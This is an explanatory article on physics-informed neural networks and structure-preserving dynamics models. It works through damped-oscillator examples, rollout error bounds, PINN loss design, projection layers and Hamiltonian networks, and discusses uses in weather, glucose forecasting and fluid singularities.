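# Physics-informed neural networks and physically impossible predictions in safety-critical systems

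## Learned models of changing systems and what makes a prediction impossible

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) is a neural network whose training loss penalises disagreement with a given differential equation. It is one of several ways to put physical knowledge into a model that otherwise learns from data. Engineers try such models on vehicles, rivers, reactors, the weather and the blood sugar of people with diabetes, because a network trained on data alone can fit its recordings closely and still predict something that cannot happen. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* that purely data-driven models carry no guarantee of physical consistency.

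All of these networks are dynamics models, which predict how the state of a system changes over time. The state is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as a car's position, heading and speed.

### Fitting a network to recordings

Suppose the real system obeys dx/dt = f(x), where x is the state and nobody has f written down in full. What people do have is recordings of the state at times t₁, t₂ and so on, over many runs. A network f̂ takes the place of f. Training starts the model from a recorded state, lets it predict the states that follow, and adjusts the network's weights to shrink the average squared gap:

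loss = (1/K) Σₖ |x(tₖ) − x̂ₖ|²

Here x(tₖ) is the recorded state, x̂ₖ the predicted one and K the number of recorded times.

A network that outputs dx/dt still needs a way to turn rates into a trajectory. In *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018) used a standard numerical solver, and the combination is called a neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE. The simplest solver, Euler's method, repeatedly estimates the state a time Δt later as x + f̂(x)Δt. Because the loss compares trajectories, training has to calculate how each weight affects the solver's output. Chen and colleagues did this by solving a second differential equation backwards in time, which avoids storing every intermediate step. The method's only physical assumption is that the state has a rate of change, so the network may learn any rate that fits the recordings, including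 one that creates energy from nothing.

Whoever trains the model also chooses how far ahead it must predict before the loss is calculated. Predicting one step takes the least computation. The model is given a recorded state, predicts the next one, and then starts again from the recording. Farenga and Manzoni (2026) explain in *Learning to evolve by matching velocities* that a model trained this way never receives its own predictions as input during training, although they make up almost all its inputs in use.

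### Why errors compound

A rollout is a long prediction made by repeatedly feeding a dynamics model its own output. The machine-learned forecast model of the European weather centre ECMWF predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead, so a ten-day forecast is a rollout of forty steps. *AIFS Single 1.1.0* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026) describes training the model first on single steps and then on rollouts that grow, one step at a time, to 72 hours.

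The arithmetic of the drift is short. Call δₙ the distance between the predicted and the true state after n steps, and e the largest error the model makes in any one step. *Flow marching for a generative PDE foundation model* (2025) gives the recursion

δₙ₊₁ ≤ e + L·δₙ

where L is the most by which the true system can stretch the distance between two nearby states in one step. Take e = 0.01 and fifty steps. With L = 0.9 the total error stays below 0.1, because the system keeps squeezing old mistakes. With L = 1 it can reach 0.5, and with L = 1.1 it can reach 11.6. These are ceilings, and a real rollout may do a good deal better.

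In continuous time, the ceiling on the error is (ε/L)(exp(Lt) − 1), as Janvier, Salomon and Meunier (2026) prove in *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations*. Here ε is the largest error in the learned rate of change, and L measures how sharply the network's output can change when its input changes slightly. A network with a tiny ε can therefore still become very inaccurate over time if it is more sensitive to small input changes than the system it models.

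This happened in their test on two bodies attracting each other by gravity. They trained networks on recordings of 8 seconds, less than one orbit, and then ran each for 100 seconds. A network trained on chunks of two steps ended with a trajectory error of 4.9 × 10¹⁵. One trained on chunks of five steps ended at 0.017, although its rate of change was slightly less accurate, because it had better learned how that rate varies from one state to the next. A low one-step error is therefore weak evidence that a long rollout will be accurate. Training on ever longer rollouts can also cause problems. Farenga and Manzoni show that, for a one-variable linear system, the training signal can vanish or explode exponentially as the horizon grows.

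### A mass on a spring

A system small enough to check by hand makes the rest easier to follow. A mass on a spring, slowed by friction, obeys

x'' + 0.1x' + x = 0

where x is the distance from rest, x' the velocity and x'' the acceleration. Pull the mass out to x = 1 and let go, so that it starts with no velocity. It swings through to −0.85, comes back to 0.73 after about 6.3 time units, and goes on losing about 27 per cent of its height each cycle. Its energy, ½x'² + ½x², starts at 0.5 and changes at the rate −0.1x'², which is never positive.

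A rollout can go wrong even for this system, and even without a network. When Euler's method is applied to the exact equation with a step of 0.2, the computed mass swings back to about 1.37 instead of 0.73, gaining energy that nothing supplied. A network trained through that solver can match the recordings only by learning a false rate of change, which in effect includes extra friction to cancel the energy the solver adds. Farenga and Manzoni report the same effect in larger systems, where models trained on trajectories overfit the solver and step size used in training.

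### How far to trust a piece of physics

The oscillator's one-line equation contains statements of very different standing. It defines velocity as the rate of change of position. Its statement that the mass cannot gain energy when nothing pushes it follows from conservation of energy. Both hold exactly, and so does conservation of mass: the water in a stretch of river changes by what flows in minus what flows out. The calculation must include every flow, however. If it omits seepage into the bank, the totals will not match even though no law has been broken.

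Friction is approximately proportional to velocity for some mechanisms over some range of speeds. Most engineering models need relations of this kind because, as *Learning Parameters and Constitutive Relationships with Physics Informed Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out, conservation laws alone do not give a closed system of equations. The models also need relations that describe, for example, how a fluid resists shearing or how fast a chemical spreads. These extra relations are called closures, and their accuracy varies widely. The same paper lists Fick's law of diffusion and Darcy's law of flow through porous ground as accurate, but says that no accurate theoretical closure exists for granular material or for most turbulence. *Learning nonlocal constitutive models with neural networks* (2020) gives another example, the drag on particles carried in a flow, which engineers take from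 empirical correlations.

*Learning Neural Constitutive Laws From Motion Observations for Generalizable PDE Dynamics* (2023) proposes enforcing the laws everyone agrees on and learning the material relations, which have always been judged in the end by how well they match experiment. This seems right, but a good match can mislead. *Bias Inheritance in Neural-Symbolic Discovery of Constitutive Closures Under Function-Class Mismatch* (2026) points out that when the recordings are not varied enough, a wrong diffusion term and a wrong reaction term can compensate for each other and produce nearly the same trajectories as the true pair.

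The 0.1 is a measured coefficient. Somebody fitted it, for this spring, on some particular day. Medicine shows how soft such numbers can be. Zhang, Que and Wang (2026), in *PMB-NN*, model the glucose level G of a person with type 1 diabetes as

dG/dt = −k(G − G₀) − S·(active insulin) + c·(active carbohydrate)

and fit the four coefficients k, G₀, S and c to each person separately. The signs are safe enough, since insulin lowers glucose and carbohydrate raises it. The sizes are less so. When they fitted the equation directly to each person's measurements, the resting level G₀ and the return rate k came out more stable than the strengths S and c. Unfortunately S is the number a dosing decision leans on most.

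Surveys usually sort physical priors (physical knowledge put into a learned model before or during training) by content instead. *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning* (Piccinini, Schulze and colleagues, 2026) lists governing equations, conservation laws and symmetries, geometry, friction and contact models, and limits on parameters. For safety, it matters more to sort priors by how far they can be trusted, because software enforces the reliable and the less reliable ones in the same way. For example, a penalty on the whole oscillator equation pushes the network to match the fitted value of 0.1 as well as the definition of velocity.

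### Impossible, or merely wrong

A prediction is physically impossible, rather than just wrong, if it breaks an exact law or a limit that follows from one.

Moldovan and colleagues show that an earlier version of ECMWF's model made physically impossible forecasts. It predicted negative rainfall, and it predicted more convective rain (rain from rising warm air) than total rain, even though convective rain is part of the total. The same version also predicted too much drizzle. A forecast of drizzle on a day that stays dry is wrong but physically possible.

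A program can catch a prediction of negative rainfall immediately, because it only has to check the rule that rainfall can't be negative, but no one can confirm that a forecast of drizzle was false until the day is over. A prediction that breaks an approximate relation is harder to judge, because the error may be in the relation rather than the prediction.

Both kinds do damage once something acts on the forecast. A planner is the part of a controller that runs the model forward to compare possible actions and find the one with the best predicted outcome. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that this search can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls model exploitation. The search can easily favour impossible predictions, because a car that could turn more tightly than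 its tyres allow, for example, would have a shorter path to almost anywhere.

Wrong but possible predictions give no such warning sign. In *From Prediction to Practice*, Namazi and Shakeri (2026) changed the background insulin of simulated patients and used several forecasting models to predict the effect on glucose. Some models got the direction of the change wrong in more than 90 per cent of cases. A plausible reason, they suggest, is that automatic pumps give more insulin when glucose is rising. More insulin therefore goes with higher glucose in the recordings, and a network fitted to them can learn the effect of insulin backwards. Each forecast taken alone may be an unremarkable glucose level. The error shows only when forecasts under two insulin plans are compared, and a dosing controller relies on that comparison.

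A person watching a screen for alarms is no better placed, because forecasters can miss low-glucose episodes without breaking any law of physics. In four groups of real patients, with alarms set to allow about two false ones a day, Namazi and Shakeri found that the forecasters gave timely warning of only 49.5 per cent of episodes that began soon after an insulin dose, compared with 67.6 per cent of the others.

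### Three measurements that can disagree

The violation rate is the share of predictions that break a stated physical limit or law. The physics residual is the amount by which a network's output fails to satisfy the equation it was given. For the oscillator, it is the value of x̂'' + 0.1x̂' + x̂, which should be zero. Error against observation is the distance between prediction and measurement, and it is the only one of the three that requires data on what actually happened.

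A model of the oscillator that has learned a friction of 0.2 instead of the true 0.1 still predicts that energy always falls, so its violation rate on the energy rule is zero. Its physics residual never exceeds 0.09, yet it predicts that the mass returns to 0.53 when the real mass returns to 0.73. If an engineer had written 0.2 into the equation by mistake, the residual would be exactly zero.

A violation rate also depends heavily on the wording of the rule. Zhang and colleagues tested whether extra insulin at high glucose lowered their model's forecast or left it unchanged. It did so in a median of 85 per cent of cases, a violation rate of about 15 per cent. But "unchanged" counts as a pass, a limitation they acknowledge by also measuring the size of the response. One of the forecasters that Namazi and Shakeri tested would pass every time because its structure prevents insulin from affecting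 the glucose output at all, yet it would be useless for choosing a dose.

### Soft constraints, hard constraints and four positions

A soft constraint penalizes a model during training for breaking a law, but the trained model can still break it, whereas a hard constraint builds the law into the model's structure so that no output can break it. Moldovan and colleagues considered a penalty for negative rain but chose a hard constraint. Their model's final layer replaces negative rainfall with zero and computes convective rain as a fraction (between zero and one) of total rainfall. It also puts similar limits on cloud cover, but it does not enforce conservation of mass or energy.

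People who build dynamics models for physical systems take roughly four approaches to using known physics. Some put the equation into the training loss, as a PINN does, and accept that this is a soft constraint. Others build the law into the network's structure. Engineers who already have a working hand-written model often prefer to keep it and train a network only on what it misses, which makes a hybrid model. Others learn mainly from data, using more and better recordings and imposing as little physics as the task allows. These approaches are combined in practice. For example, ECMWF's forecaster was trained on more than four decades of weather data and has a hard constraint in its last layer.

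## The case for putting physical law in the training loss

Adding the equation to the training loss requires less redesign than the other ways of using known physics. The engineer can keep an ordinary network and write the law once, in a few lines of code. *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)* (Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis, 2017) gave the method its name and the form that most people still use.

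A PINN takes a place and a time as inputs and returns the state there. Computing the state at t = 50 therefore takes one evaluation, without stepping through earlier times as a neural ODE does. But a basic PINN learns only one solution, for one starting state and one set of external conditions. If the mass on the spring starts with a push instead of from rest, the network needs retraining.

### From an equation to a loss

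Write û(t, z) for the network's output at time t and place z, and suppose the law has the form

∂u/∂t + N[u] = 0

where N stands for everything else in the equation, including its coefficients and its derivatives in space. Putting the network's output into the left-hand side gives the physics residual, r(t, z) = ∂û/∂t + N[û]. An exact solution has r = 0 everywhere.

Computing r requires derivatives of the network's output with respect to its inputs, which automatic differentiation provides. A network is a chain of simple operations, and the software combines their known derivatives using the chain rule. For a network with one neuron, x̂ = w₂ tanh(w₁t), the result is w₁w₂(1 − tanh²(w₁t)), which is exact apart from rounding. Repeating the procedure gives the second derivative, but this works only if the network's curve is smooth enough. Many modern networks consist of straight-line pieces,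 whose second derivative is zero almost everywhere, so they are useless for an equation that contains an acceleration. Raissi and colleagues used tanh, which avoids this problem because it is smooth.

No computer can check r at every place and time. Training checks it at the collocation points, which the engineer scatters over the region of interest. They need no measurements, so extra ones cost only computation. The full loss adds three more terms for whatever else the engineer knows:

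L = wₚLₚ + wₛLₛ + wₑLₑ + wₘLₘ

Lₚ = (1/Nₚ) Σᵢ |r(tᵢ, zᵢ)|², over the collocation points

Lₛ = (1/Nₛ) Σᵢ |û(0, zᵢ) − u₀(zᵢ)|², where u₀ is the known starting state

Lₑ = (1/Nₑ) Σᵢ |û(tᵢ, zᵢ) − g(tᵢ, zᵢ)|², where g is the known value at the edges, such as zero velocity at a pipe wall

Lₘ = (1/Nₘ) Σᵢ |û(tᵢ, zᵢ) − uᵢ|², where the uᵢ are measurements

An optimiser then adjusts the network to make L small. The multipliers wₚ, wₛ, wₑ and wₘ set how much each kind of error counts, and physics does not determine their values. For the oscillator, Lₚ is a squared acceleration and Lₘ a squared distance, so there is no natural way to convert one into the other. Raissi and colleagues added their terms together, which is equivalent to setting every multiplier to 1.

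### The oscillator by hand

The mass on a spring has no edges and no places, only a time, so with no measurements the loss shrinks to Lₚ and Lₛ. Take the trial function x̂ = 1 − t²/2 in place of a network. It starts at 1 with zero velocity, as it should, so Lₛ is zero. Its velocity is −t and its acceleration is −1, which makes the physics residual

−1 + 0.1(−t) + (1 − t²/2) = −0.1t − t²/2

At collocation points t = 0, 1 and 2 this gives 0, −0.6 and −2.2, so Lₚ is (0 + 0.36 + 4.84)/3 = 1.73. The trial function treats the spring's pull as constant, which is right at the moment of release and increasingly wrong afterwards. If the only collocation point were at t = 0, Lₚ would be 0 and would not detect this error.

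With one adjustable number a, the prediction becomes x̂ = 1 − t²/2 + at³, and training is school algebra. Lₚ is smallest at a = 0.101, where it falls to 0.007. The predicted position at t = 2 moves from −1 to −0.19, and the true position is −0.33. The fit used the equation but no measurements after the start. A real PINN does the same with thousands of adjustable numbers. However, Lₚ fell by a factor of more than 200 while the error at t = 2 fell by a factor of less than 5, and how far a small physics loss can be trusted is a large, separate question.

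### Training the coefficient too

If the friction coefficient c is unknown, the residual becomes x̂'' + cx̂' + x̂, and the optimiser adjusts c along with the network. Engineers call this an inverse problem because it means working back from the system's behaviour to its equation.

The equation alone cannot determine c, because every value of c has an exact solution with zero residual. Measurements determine the curve, and c can then be found by minimizing the residual on that curve. At t = 1 the real mass is at 0.555, with velocity −0.801 and acceleration −0.475. The residual there is 0.080 − 0.801c, which is zero only when c is 0.1. At t = 0 the velocity is zero and c drops out of the residual, so data from the moment of release contain no information about friction. The estimate is also sensitive to measurement error, since an error of 0.02 in the acceleration shifts c to 0.125.

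In the second half of their work, *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part II)* (2017), the same three authors tried this on Burgers' equation,

∂u/∂t + λ₁u ∂u/∂z − λ₂ ∂²u/∂z² = 0

a simplified model of flow in which fast fluid catches up with slow fluid and forms a steep front. The coefficient λ₂ is the viscosity. From 2,000 scattered values of u, the PINN recovered λ₁ to within 0.1 per cent and λ₂ to within 0.5 per cent. With 10 per cent noise in the data the errors were 0.1 and 6.4 per cent. The viscosity is harder for much the same reason as the friction: its true value is about 0.003, so it multiplies a small term that errors elsewhere can easily hide.

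Raissi and colleagues describe the method as very robust to noise, and it was for λ₁. The results for the viscosity, λ₂, were more erratic. With 500 values, the error in λ₂ was 13.9 per cent on clean data and 0.5 per cent on data with 1 per cent noise. Since noise doesn't improve data, most of the 13.9 per cent error probably came from training.

They also recovered the coefficients from only two snapshots of about 200 points each. For this, the network outputs the states at many intermediate stages between the snapshots, and the loss requires a standard solver's formula to connect those stages to both snapshots. With 10 per cent noise, the viscosity error was 84 per cent for snapshots 0.2 time units apart and 1.6 per cent for snapshots 0.8 apart, probably because the noise obscured the change in the flow over the shorter gap.

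### Forerunners

The central idea dates from the 1990s. Dissanayake and Phan-Thien used a neural network and point collocation to turn a partial differential equation into a minimisation problem, and tried it on two examples. Lagaris, Likas and Fotiadis, in *Artificial Neural Networks for Solving Ordinary and Partial Differential Equations*, also minimised the squared residual over a set of points, but they wrote the solution in a form that satisfies the starting conditions whatever the network outputs, so the loss didn't need to include them. For the mass on a spring, that form is x̂ = 1 + t²N(t), where N is the network. The trial function above has N = −½ throughout.

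One of their tests was also a damped oscillator, with twice the friction and an external force. They used ten hidden units and ten evenly spaced points between t = 0 and t = 2, and plotted the error between those points and a little beyond them. They had to derive the formulas for the network's derivatives by hand.

By 2017 standard software did that automatically for networks of any depth. Raissi and colleagues used it, and put measurements and unknown coefficients into the same loss as the equation. Their journal article, *Physics-informed neural networks* (2019), covers both forward and inverse problems and is the usual reference for the method. Lecture slides by Perdikaris, a co-author, titled *Understanding and mitigating gradient flow pathologies in physics informed neural networks*, trace the method to a 1992 paper by Psichogios and Ungar, and then to Lagaris and colleagues.

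### Less data, no mesh, almost any equation

The argument for PINNs starts with the fact that experiments on physical systems are expensive, which limits the data available for training. A network with thousands of weights can fit a hundred measurements in countless ways, most of them absurd between the measured points. Adding a physics term to the loss penalises these absurd fits. Raissi and colleagues describe the term as a regulariser, which narrows the set of acceptable answers, and argue that it lets a network generalise from a small data set.

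Their first demonstration used Burgers' equation with known coefficients. A network with 3,021 weights received 100 values of the solution u from the starting time and the edges of the region, plus 10,000 collocation points. After about a minute of training on one graphics card, its relative error over the whole region, including the steep front, was 0.067 per cent.

This is a good result for solving an equation, but weaker evidence about learning from scarce data. The hundred values were exact samples of the starting and edge conditions, which, together with the equation, already determine the whole solution. A conventional solver works from the same information. The result doesn't show how well the method would learn from a hundred noisy readings of a river whose equation is only half known.

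The effect of the number of collocation points on accuracy was also hard to predict. With the same 100 values, the error was 6.6 per cent with 2,000 points, 27 per cent with 4,000 and 0.07 per cent with 7,000. Accuracy generally improved with more points, but Raissi and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees that training will find the best solution. In their experience, training works well if the equation has a unique solution, the network is large enough and there are enough collocation points.

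Conventional solvers divide the region into a mesh of small cells, and building a mesh fine enough for a steep front can be laborious. A PINN needs only scattered points, which is convenient in one or two dimensions. The inventors of PINNs warn that the number of points needed may become a severe bottleneck in higher dimensions.

The argument for this method that needs the fewest caveats is its generality. To change the physics, the engineer changes the lines of code that compute the residual r. The same method that solved Burgers' equation also solved a version of Schrödinger's equation, with complex-valued waves and periodic boundary conditions, to a relative error of 0.2 per cent from 50 initial values. Any differential equation can go into the loss, including an incorrect one.

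### Singularities in fluid equations

PINNs have produced their most precise results in mathematics, where the equation is exact by definition and the aim is to find out what follows from it. Some equations of fluid motion have solutions that start smooth but can develop an infinite velocity gradient in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity, or blow-up. No real fluid does this, so a network that obeyed such an equation perfectly would still predict something physically impossible.

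Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, searched for singularities in which the flow keeps its shape while it shrinks towards a point. If the blow-up comes at t = 1, they write

u(z, t) = (1 − t)ᵏ Φ(y), with y = z/(1 − t)^(1+λ)

Time then drops out, leaving an equation for a fixed shape Φ and a number λ that sets how fast the shape shrinks. Smooth shapes seem to exist only for isolated values of λ. Finding λ is therefore an inverse problem, and *Singularity Formation* (2026) treats it as one. Since there are no measurements, the requirement that Φ be smooth constrains λ, as data constrained the friction coefficient.

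Many of these singularities are unstable, which means that the slightest disturbance sends the flow somewhere else. A simulation that steps forward in time makes small errors that grow and push it off course. A PINN looks for the whole shape at once and avoids this. Wang, Bennani and colleagues found new unstable singularities in the equations for flow through porous ground and in the Boussinesq equations, which closely match frictionless flow around an axis inside a wall. These are the largest residuals they found on a dense grid of test points, by order of magnitude:

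| Equation | Solutions | Largest physics residual |
|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional model (Córdoba-Córdoba-Fontelos) | Stable and first unstable | 10⁻¹³ |
| One-dimensional model (Córdoba-Córdoba-Fontelos) | Second unstable | 10⁻⁷ |
| Flow through porous ground | Stable and three unstable | 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| Boussinesq | Stable and three unstable | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

The figure of 10⁻¹³ is close to the computer's rounding error. An earlier PINN had reached about 10⁻³ on the Boussinesq equations.

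Standard PINN training would not have reached this result. A flow of zero everywhere satisfies these equations exactly, so the team wrote the loss to require a non-zero value at a chosen point. They built the flow's known symmetries, and its decay at large distances, into the network's form. They replaced the usual optimiser with the Gauss-Newton method, which uses the curvature of the loss and is practical only for small networks. For the most precise solutions, they trained a second network on the error left by the first, which cut the residual by another five orders of magnitude for the one-dimensional model. They describe this as a specialised tool for discovery and say they are not offering PINNs as general-purpose solvers.

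Two months later Wang, Léger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks*, reduced the residual of every known solution of the one-dimensional model to 10⁻¹³ and confirmed a fourth unstable solution for porous ground. They divided the residual by the local steepness so that steep parts of the solution no longer dominated the loss. Without this step, networks started from different random weights all reached residuals of about 10⁻⁶, but their solutions differed by 10⁻⁴ on average and by 10⁻³ in the steep region. With it, the solutions agreed to about 10⁻⁸. The value of λ for the second unstable solution of the one-dimensional model also changed, from 0.4703 to 0.4713, even though the earlier solution had a residual of only 10⁻⁷.

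*Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on ℝ³* (Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar, September 2026) reports a candidate singularity for frictionless flow in unlimited space, with no wall and no outside force. Previous PINNs had failed on this problem. In *Stable Singularity of the Euler Equations on R³ without forcing* (2026), Anandkumar, blogging as Tensorial Professor, writes that PINNs commonly fail by collapsing to a trivial solution. The new network reached a mean squared residual of about 10⁻¹⁰, or a typical residual of 10⁻⁵. This is much larger than the 10⁻¹³ of the one-dimensional model, but the problem is much harder.

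The team then converted the network's answer into piecewise polynomials and used interval arithmetic, which tracks every rounding error, to prove that the residual nowhere exceeds about 10⁻³. They still have to prove that a true singularity exists near the approximate one. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) called it a promising candidate but warned that the missing part might take enormous effort. Other methods have overtaken PINNs on the most famous of these questions. In the same week, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a computer-checked proof, found by one of the company's internal AI systems, that solutions to the equations of ordinary viscous flow can also blow up.

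A candidate solution found by a PINN can still be correct, however. Wang, Bennani and colleagues report that a PINN first found the self-similar shape for frictionless flow bounded by a wall, and that Chen and Hou then proved the blow-up rigorously with a computer-assisted proof. In this field, a candidate with a small residual still has to be checked. A car controller's predictions get no such proof, and the friction coefficients in its equation are known to perhaps two digits, so a residual of 10⁻¹³ would not help.

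### Quantities nobody can measure

PINNs can also estimate quantities the sensors don't measure, which is more useful for safety. In the best-known example, a simulated flow past a cylinder, Raissi and colleagues again used a PINN. They gave it 5,000 velocity readings, one per cent of the simulation's data, but no pressure readings. The equations of viscous flow link the pressure gradient to the velocity and its derivatives, so the physics term let the network recover the pressure field up to a constant. The network also estimated the equations' two unknown coefficients to within 0.08 and 4.7 per cent, or 0.2 and 5.7 per cent with 1 per cent noise in the data.

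Pressure puts load on bridge piers and artery walls, so the appeal is obvious. But the test was mild. It covered one regular, repeating flow, the data came from a simulation of the same equations used in the loss, and the pressure was judged by comparing pictures.

A current example of the inverse problem comes from medicine. In the glucose equation of Zhang and colleagues, the strength of insulin is the counterpart of the friction. They checked the direction of the forecasts, which is not yet enough to justify letting the model choose a dose. Anandkumar lists fusion plasma and medical devices, without test results, among the uses of physics-informed learning and of neural operators, networks that learn the solutions to a family of equations instead of just one.

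Piccinini and colleagues make the same argument about scarce data in robotics, where experiments need special hardware and human supervision, and some are dangerous. They also point out that physics in the loss is active only during training. The finished network therefore runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same size, but the law remains a soft constraint. Most of the work they survey instead builds the physics into the network's architecture, where it stays active when the network is used.

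## The case for building physical law into the network's structure

A physics loss lowers the average violation of a physical law at the collocation points, but it doesn't guarantee that the prediction for a new input will obey the law. This matters because a controller acts on one prediction at a time. The argument for hard constraints is that if a law matters for safety, the model should be unable to violate it. Spotorno, Leal Filho and Fröhlich (2025), in *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning*, add that the small violations that remain under a penalty can compound over a long rollout into an unsafe prediction.

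A penalty leaves a violation even on the training data. For example, the flows at a junction of three pipes must sum to zero if flow in counts as positive and flow out as negative, but slightly inaccurate meters might give readings that sum to 0.6. If a very flexible network is trained on the squared error against these readings plus w times the square of the sum of its predicted flows, the loss is lowest when those flows sum to 0.6/(1 + 3w), which is 0.15 for w = 1 and 0.02 for w = 10. No finite w brings the sum to zero, and with a huge w the penalty far outweighs the rest of the loss.

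Some methods solve a constrained problem at every training step, which often works better than a plain penalty. But as Spotorno and colleagues point out, the solver is usually removed before the model is used, so whether the network's predictions obey the law again depends only on what it learned in training.

### Output forms that fit the start and the edges

The cheapest hard constraint is a formula wrapped around the network. Cardoso-Bihlo and Bihlo (2023), in *Exactly conservative physics-informed neural networks and deep operator networks for dynamical systems*, write the state as

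û(t) = u₀ + ((t − t₀)/(t₁ − t₀)) N(t)

where N is an ordinary network, u₀ the known starting state, and t₀ and t₁ the ends of the time interval. At t = t₀ the fraction is zero, so û equals u₀ whatever N outputs, even before training. The older form of Lagaris, Likas and Fotiadis, with t² in place of the fraction, fixes the starting velocity as well.

The same trick works at edges. If water in a straight channel must be still at the walls z = 0 and z = 1, then

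û(t, z) = u₀(z) + t·z(1 − z)·N(t, z)

meets the wall condition and the starting condition together, provided the starting profile u₀ is itself zero at the walls.

Such forms add almost no computation, and they remove terms from the loss along with the multipliers that would need tuning. Finding the right formula is easy for a straight channel but hard for flow around a turbine blade, which requires a function that is zero everywhere on the blade and nowhere else in the flow. The form also treats the starting state as exact, so training can't correct a sensor error in it. After the starting time and away from the boundaries, the network can still violate the equation.

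### Projection onto a linear law

Many balances have the form Ay = b, where y is the list of predicted numbers and each row of A, with its entry in b, states one balance. A projection layer replaces the network's output y with the nearest y' that satisfies all of them:

y' = y − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹(Ay − b)

The term Ay − b is the amount by which the prediction violates each balance, and the matrices in front of it convert that amount into the smallest change to the prediction that removes the violation. Multiplying both sides by A gives Ay' = Ay − (Ay − b) = b, so the corrected prediction satisfies every balance.

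For the junction, A is the row (1, 1, 1) and b is 0. A network predicts flows of (5.0, −3.2, −1.2), which sum to 0.6. Since AAᵀ = 3, the formula subtracts 0.6/3 = 0.2 from each flow and gives (4.8, −3.4, −1.4), which sums to zero.

If the true flows obey the law, this step never makes the prediction worse. With true flows of (4.9, −3.5, −1.4), for example, the prediction's distance from the truth falls from 0.37 to 0.14. This follows from Pythagoras' theorem, because the step moves the prediction at right angles to the set of flows that obey the law. It removes the part of the error in that direction and leaves the rest unchanged. If the junction leaks, the true flows don't sum to zero, and the layer can make a good prediction worse.

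*Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Linear Equality Constraints* (2024) presents this as a fixed final layer that can be added to any existing network and is active in both training and use. The balances may also include the network's inputs, so that what enters a chemical plant limits what can leave it. Training through the layer changes what the network learns, because the loss depends only on the projected output. The raw outputs (5.0, −3.2, −1.2) and (6.0, −2.2, −0.2) both project to (4.8, −3.4, −1.4), so they have the same loss. Training therefore doesn't teach the network to make its raw outputs satisfy the balances, and the layer has to stay on permanently.

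When A is fixed, software can compute the matrices once, and each projection then takes one small matrix multiplication. But the layer enforces only the balances in A. For example, if three chemical fractions must sum to 1 and the network predicts (0.90, 0.35, 0.05), the layer subtracts 0.1 from each and returns (0.80, 0.25, −0.05). The fractions now sum to 1, but the third is negative, which is physically impossible.

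Nonlinear laws are also harder to enforce. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) uses the exact formula for linear laws but needs Newton's method, which improves an answer in repeated steps, for general nonlinear ones. *PL-KKT-hPINN* (2026) instead approximates the nonlinear law with linear pieces and projects the network's output onto them.

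### Learning an energy instead of a motion

Projection repairs a prediction after the network has made it. Hamiltonian networks restrict the motions that a model can represent in the first place. A Hamiltonian H(q, p) is a function, usually the total energy, of a system's positions q and momenta p, and its slopes determine the motion:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p  and  dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

For the mass on a spring without friction, H = ½q² + ½p². Hamilton's equations give dq/dt = p, the velocity for a mass of 1, and dp/dt = −q, the pull of the spring.

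An ordinary dynamics model outputs the two rates separately. *Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski, 2019) had the network output the single number H instead, and used automatic differentiation to calculate the rates from the slopes of H. Training adjusted the weights until these rates matched the recorded ones, without needing any recorded energies.

Khoo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Separable Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, give the short derivation of why H stays constant. By the chain rule,

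dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(dq/dt) + (∂H/∂p)(dp/dt) = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0

The terms cancel for any H, including the meaningless one in an untrained network. So the guarantee applies to the learned H, which may differ from the true energy.

Suppose the network learns H = 0.55q² + 0.5p² for the spring. If the mass is released from rest at q = 1, its true energy along the predicted path oscillates between 0.5 and 0.55 indefinitely. But the learned spring is 10 per cent too stiff, so the predicted mass oscillates about 5 per cent too fast. After ten cycles, the model places it on the wrong side of its resting point.

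Greydanus and colleagues found that their Hamiltonian network mainly reduced the energy error in long rollouts, and predicted rates of change more accurately on only some systems. On a simulated frictionless spring, it matched an ordinary network on the rates of change, but its mean squared error in energy over rollouts was 0.0004, compared with 0.17 for the ordinary network. On two simulated bodies attracting each other, the Hamiltonian network had a lower energy error, and its error in the rates of change was about a tenth of the ordinary network's. On recordings of a real pendulum, which loses a little energy to friction, its energy error was again lower, at 0.014 compared with 0.39, but its error in the rates of change on held-out data was higher, at 0.0060 compared with 0.0022. A Hamiltonian network cannot represent friction, so it modelled the pendulum as if it lost no energy.

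The proof that H stays constant also assumes continuous time, while a computer simulates time in discrete steps, so Euler's method would still add energy to a Hamiltonian network's rollout. Greydanus and colleagues used a more accurate solver with a very tight error tolerance, which takes more computation. Piccinini and colleagues describe variational integrator networks as an alternative. These have a built-in time-stepping rule that preserves the same structure.

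In many mechanical systems, H is the sum of a part that depends only on q and a part that depends only on p. Khoo and colleagues also imposed this property in three ways, two soft and one hard. The first added training examples that paired the position from one recording with the momentum from another. The second added a penalty on ∂²H/∂q∂p, which is zero when H splits this way. The third built H as the sum of two separate networks, one for q and one for p, and it is the only version that splits exactly for every input. The penalty also had a multiplier to tune, and the heaviest setting they tried took longer to train than the lightest.

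### Lagrangian networks

Sensors rarely measure momentum, and working it out from velocity requires the masses. Lagrangian networks avoid the problem by using positions q and velocities v. The Lagrangian ℒ is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, and the motion follows from

d/dt(∂ℒ/∂v) − ∂ℒ/∂q = τ

where τ stands for forces that ℒ doesn't cover, such as motors and friction. For the mass on a spring, ℒ = ½v² − ½x² gives x'' + x = τ, and setting τ = −0.1x' brings back the friction.

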